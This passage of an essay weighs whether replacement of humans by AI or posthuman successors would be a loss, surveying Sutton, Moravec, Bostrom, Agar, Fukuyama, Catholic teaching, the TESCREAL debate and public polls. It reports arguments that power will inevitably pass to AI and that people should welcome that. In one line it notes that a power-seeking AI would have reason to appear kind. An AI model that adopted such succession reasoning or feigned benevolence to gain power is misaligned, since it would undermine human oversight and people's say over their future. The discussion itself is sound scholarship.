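She could avoid even that loss by postponing her play, but only if the competition eventually ended. If she worked as hard as her rivals and saved as much, her copies would multiply as fast as theirs, and she could enjoy herself afterward. But as long as a rival could still take her chips or outbid her for energy, she would have to keep working. She would therefore need the coordination or secure property rights that the plan was supposed to make unnecessary.

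## Whether replacement by machine-like descendants would be a loss

People disagree about whether it would be a loss if competition led to a future without biological humans. In June 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. When Douthat asked more bluntly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, but added that he would like people to "radically solve these problems", chiefly death.

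*The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) concluded that Thiel and his fellow billionaires were sick of the human species, and suggested sending them to Mars. The Spectator's *The real threat of AI is spiritual* said it was disturbing that someone so influential seemed unsure whether humans were worth preserving. The Christian magazine Comment called Thiel's hesitation "the pause heard round the world". But a few seconds of silence are weak evidence of contempt for humanity, especially as Thiel did say yes. His hesitation also makes some sense, because he wants people to become immortal and able to change their whole bodies and minds. If that happened, whether the human race had endured would depend on whether the immortals were still human.

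In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Torres argues that many transhumanists say they oppose human extinction but object only to the final kind, because they count posthuman descendants as human. By that definition, humanity could survive even if *Homo sapiens* died out next year.

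### Machines as children

Hans Moravec thought of the replacement of humans by machines as a kind of inheritance. People already pass on language, mathematics and cooking through teaching rather than DNA. A machine that learned these things from us would be our heir in that respect, and most parents are glad when their children surpass them. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec wrote that we should give the machines every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute.

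Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, gave a four-step argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
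4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people augmented by it. This prediction doesn't show that anyone should welcome the change, but he gives separate reasons for welcoming it. He sees the universe as having moved from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but a designed mind could understand itself and improve. He thinks we can choose whether to regard such minds as our offspring. In *The future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he urges people to embrace the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

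Patel accepted all four steps, but kinship with AI did not reassure him as it does Sutton. He said that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He thought people should treat AI as good parents treat their children, making sure they are honest and refuse to do harm but not planning their careers. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or governments, and that humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. He also agreed that change should be voluntary.

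That last concession is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If nobody can speak for humanity, people would have to consent to succession one by one, and those who refused would need some way to keep their share of resources and power. Sutton's fourth step implies they would lose that share.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, defends succession on moral grounds. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures might one day live better lives than human children would with the same resources. Shiller argues that when this becomes possible, we ought to have artificial children instead of human ones. Nobody would have to die early, because the argument concerns only who comes into existence next. But by the same reasoning, a couple with a hereditary illness should leave having children to healthier couples whenever food is short. Most people think that parents may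 have a child of their own even if somebody else's would be happier, and Shiller needs to explain why a whole species may not do the same.

### What successors would have to keep

Nick Bostrom thinks the value of a posthuman future depends on what the posthumans are like. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a highly productive society with astonishing technology but no conscious beings to benefit from it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children.

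Bostrom doesn't think that successors have to remain biologically human, however. In "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), he argued that posthumans could have as much moral worth as people do. He wrote that technology and society have always shaped human nature, along with DNA. A hunter-gatherer might find a modern office worker, who reads all day and expects to live past 80, a very odd human. Our descendants might feel no more degraded by their differences from us than we do by our differences from hunter-gatherers.

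Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls a machine that meets conditions like these a "worthy successor". According to Torres, he means a mind so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it control the government in humanity's place. Faggella held a symposium on the idea in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025, and said people from all the top Western AI labs came. At another event, in New York, he asked whether our moral hopes should stay tied forever to "23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs). He suggested that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.

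Faggella's definition also includes the ability to survive, which is an odd thing to count towards worthiness, since bacteria are better at surviving than we are. Even a list limited to moral qualities could leave out something important. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a mind that has nearly all our values but never gets bored. It might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever.

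Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences "who still care about each other" and have fun. But Yudkowsky expects that current methods won't produce such superintelligences.

In practice, people would have to judge the successor before handing over power, and they might not be able to reverse a mistake. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason to seem kind. Supporters of worthy succession who take this seriously should probably not hurry, since waiting even a century would not make a worthy successor less worthy.

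### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar would object even if the successors were conscious, kind and happy with their lives. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defined radical enhancement as improving important human abilities far beyond what is now possible for people. He argued that some experiences are valuable for one species and not for another. A woman who became a thousand times more intelligent might think of her marriage roughly as she now thinks of a toy she loved at three. Her new life could be excellent by her new standards, but she would have lost things she is right to value now.

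Agar accepts smaller improvements. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argued that we care about achievements partly because we can imagine ourselves in the achiever's place. His argument fits chess quite well, since most fans still prefer to watch people even though programs play far better.

The Oxford philosopher G.A. Cohen gave a more general reason to resist replacement. He thought we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even when we could replace it with something slightly better. Parents, for example, don't want to exchange their daughter for a cleverer girl. Someone who values humanity this way can admit that its successors would be better and still want humanity to continue.

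The best reply is that adults rarely wish they had stayed six, and a posthuman might look back on human life in the same way. Agar can answer that growing up is part of a human life and leaves people able to understand children, whereas a radically enhanced person might no longer understand her friends. This seems right if only a few people are enhanced, but Agar's objection is weaker if her friends are enhanced too.

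Agar's argument also works better for people alive now than for those born later, because a posthuman who was never human has given nothing up. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler partly fills this gap in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where he argues that much of what we do now depends on our confidence that others will live on after us. A historian may lose interest in her work if she learns that nobody will read it. Machine successors might read it, but they might have little interest in human history.

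### Human nature, equality and rights

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, worries that enhancement could undermine equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share something essential beneath their differences in talent, looks and wealth. He called it Factor X, and thought it came from human nature as a whole rather than from any single trait such as reason. He feared that people who redesigned that nature might claim more rights than everyone else. In a 2004 article in *Foreign Policy*, he wrote that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism.

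Machine-like minds would make this problem worse than he described. If the firm in an earlier example ran a thousand copies of its best engineer and each copy had a vote, the firm could create voters whenever there was an election. If the copies shared one vote, a thousand people who think and feel separately would have less say than a thousand ordinary citizens.

Bostrom and the American philosopher Allen Buchanan deny that equality depends on a shared nature. Buchanan argues that anyone who can reason and be held responsible has full rights, and that greater abilities don't bring more. This explains well why enhanced people shouldn't have more rights, but Fukuyama also worried about whether they would accept this reasoning. Agar strengthens the worry by pointing out that most people think it acceptable to experiment on mice to save human lives, and that beings as far above us as we are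 above mice might reason the same way about us.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to people designing other people. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he considered parents who choose their child's genes. A teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it, but not with an intention that her parents built into her body before birth. Habermas thought this could stop her from seeing herself as the author of her own life and as her parents' equal.

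A common reply is that nobody consents to their own genes anyway. Habermas can answer that genes left to chance don't serve anyone's plans for the child. His argument seems fairly weak against a gene that slightly lowers the risk of heart disease, which nearly any child would be glad to have. It is much stronger against the mind designed to enjoy auditing accounts and nothing else. That mind would happily agree to its job, but only because somebody had removed every reason it might have had to refuse. The objection mostly doesn't apply to an adult who chooses an implant for herself.

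Catholic theologians reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, describes human dignity as a gift from God that people neither construct nor earn. It calls the transhumanist search for immortality through technology naive and arrogant. The commission welcomes what is good in science and doesn't ask people to accept every limit of their condition, but it rejects any "substitution or suppression of the human". Mares (2026) reported the commission's warning that a world ruled by machines could replace the living God with a "virtual God".

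People who don't believe in God have little reason to accept this account of where dignity comes from. It does have the attractive result that a person with severe dementia has exactly as much dignity as a Nobel laureate. But if dignity doesn't depend on abilities, an enhanced person should have it too. The theologians' objection therefore works best against replacing people altogether, or against treating ordinary human life as a defect.

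In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV used his first encyclical, a letter setting out church teaching, to call for more international regulation of AI. Soon afterwards, at a festival in Aspen, Thiel said this meant the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists". Walters (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel reasoned that Americans might listen to the pope and slow down, while people in China would not. Fukuyama, who shared the stage, defended democratic institutions. Even if Thiel is right about China, his argument concerns the effects of regulation and doesn't bear on whether human nature is worth preserving.

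### Extinction or growth

These disagreements affect what people count as an AI catastrophe. The table shows roughly how people with each view would judge four possible futures.

| Future | Moravec and Sutton | Bostrom | Agar | Fukuyama and the theologians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses to upload, and no more biological children are born | Growth | Growth, if the uploads are conscious | A loss, even if they are happy | Catastrophe |
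| Kind, conscious AI systems peacefully replace people | Growth | Possibly good | A loss | Catastrophe |
| Unconscious machines replace people | Possibly growth | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Humans survive and ban radical enhancement forever | A missed opportunity | Possibly a catastrophe | Good | Good |

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included anything that would permanently and drastically limit the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that doesn't mention humans. A permanent worldwide ban on posthumans might fit that definition, although Fukuyama would see it as a success.

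Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that unconscious machines replace people, a 30 percent chance that kind, conscious machines do, a 20 percent chance of a permanent ban on enhancement, and a 40 percent chance of futures that nobody minds. On Fukuyama's view, the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent, because both kinds of replacement count. On Bostrom's view, it could be 30 percent, with 10 points from unconscious machines and 20 from the ban, which is the outcome Fukuyama wants most. Two people could therefore make the same forecast and support opposite policies.

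Survey questions can hide disagreement about whether replacement would be a loss. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. A peaceful handover to kind machines would presumably count as disempowerment, but a researcher who agreed with Sutton might not think the question was about that kind of outcome.

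### Eugenics and the race to build AI

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile Torres object to transhumanism on political grounds. In a 2024 paper, they grouped it with extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper aims to explain why AGI became such a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace that goal through transhumanism to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

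Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, a first wave of eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Gebru and Torres date a second wave to the later twentieth century, when genetic technology raised the possibility of redesigning individuals. They want researchers to build AI systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI.

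Transhumanism is historically linked to eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks listed the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to arrive before it mattered. But an idea with ugly origins can still be right, and the methods differ in an important way. American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, while most transhumanists insist that enhancement should be each person's own choice.

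Choice is a weaker safeguard than it seems, as the example of the two lawyers competing for a bonus shows. Even when people can choose, ranking minds by intelligence and hoping that better ones will replace the rest is close to what eugenicists did, including when the better minds are machines. Shiller's argument comes especially close. Transhumanism doesn't require this ranking, since someone can want a longer life without believing that it would make her worth more than her neighbours.

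The main reply comes from Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which argues that the acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are to blame for the deaths of sick and hungry people it could have saved. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that most outsiders don't, such as that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise find Republicans and Democrats very similar. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them.

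The environmental group Globaïa words the claim more carefully in its notes on the paper, saying that many people associated with these movements don't hold all the views described and that the paper is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. This version is easier to defend and helps explain why people at AI companies talk about uploading, but it is much less useful for predicting what someone wants to do about AI. Torres lists Yudkowsky among the "pro-extinctionists" because of the trade he would make in a thought experiment, yet both Yudkowsky and Torres oppose building AGI now.

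La Nación's *Por qué los oligarcas tecnológicos están dispuestos a arriesgar el apocalipsis*, a newspaper column from September 2026, connects the same hopes to recklessness. Executives usually say they keep building dangerous AI because otherwise somebody else would. The column treats this as a serious argument that leaves out their dreams of escaping death or the Earth. Such dreams plausibly motivate some executives. Torres goes further and says that support for human extinction is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. The evidence is largely quotations from prominent people and the technologist Jaron Lanier's account of his conversations, which don't show how many people in AI companies agree.

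### What the public thinks

Most Americans don't want a brain implant that would make them think better. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked 4,726 US adults about implants that would give healthy people much better cognitive abilities, and 32 percent said they would want one. In November 2021 Pew asked 10,260 adults about computer chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately, and 20 percent said they would want one. The questions differed, so opinion may not have changed between the polls. In the 2021 poll, 13 percent thought widespread use of the chips would be good for society, 56 percent thought it would be bad and 31 percent weren't sure.

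Support depended heavily on the implant's purpose. In the same 2021 poll, 77 percent favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move, and 64 percent to treat mental decline in old age. Neuralink's trials therefore have public support, but the merger that Musk hopes they will lead to does not.

Pollsters have rarely asked about uploading. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, mostly psychologists in Finland, published four studies on it in 2018. Participants more familiar with science fiction tended to approve of uploading, while those more easily disgusted tended to condemn it. The participants weren't a representative sample, so the results are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many do.

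The closest evidence on machine successors comes from polls about building them. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to animals and AI, surveyed US adults in 2021 and 2023, collecting 3,500 responses. In 2023, 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, and 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. People can consistently hold both views, just as someone can oppose cloning and still think a cloned child should have rights.

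In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 US adults. Sixty-four percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who would welcome a safe superintelligence and people who would never accept one, so the poll doesn't measure how many would reject a worthy successor.

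Opinions about unfamiliar technology can also change quickly once it exists. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said producing test-tube babies was against God's will. By 1978, when the first was born, more than half said they would use IVF if they were married and couldn't have a child. Opinions about brain implants might change in the same way if the early users do well.

Even a stable majority wouldn't show that Agar is right about what people would lose or that Fukuyama is right about equality. Polling people after they had been enhanced wouldn't settle either question, because the enhancement might have changed what they valued. Polls are more relevant to Sutton's condition that succession should be voluntary, and judging by their answers so far, most Americans would not volunteer.
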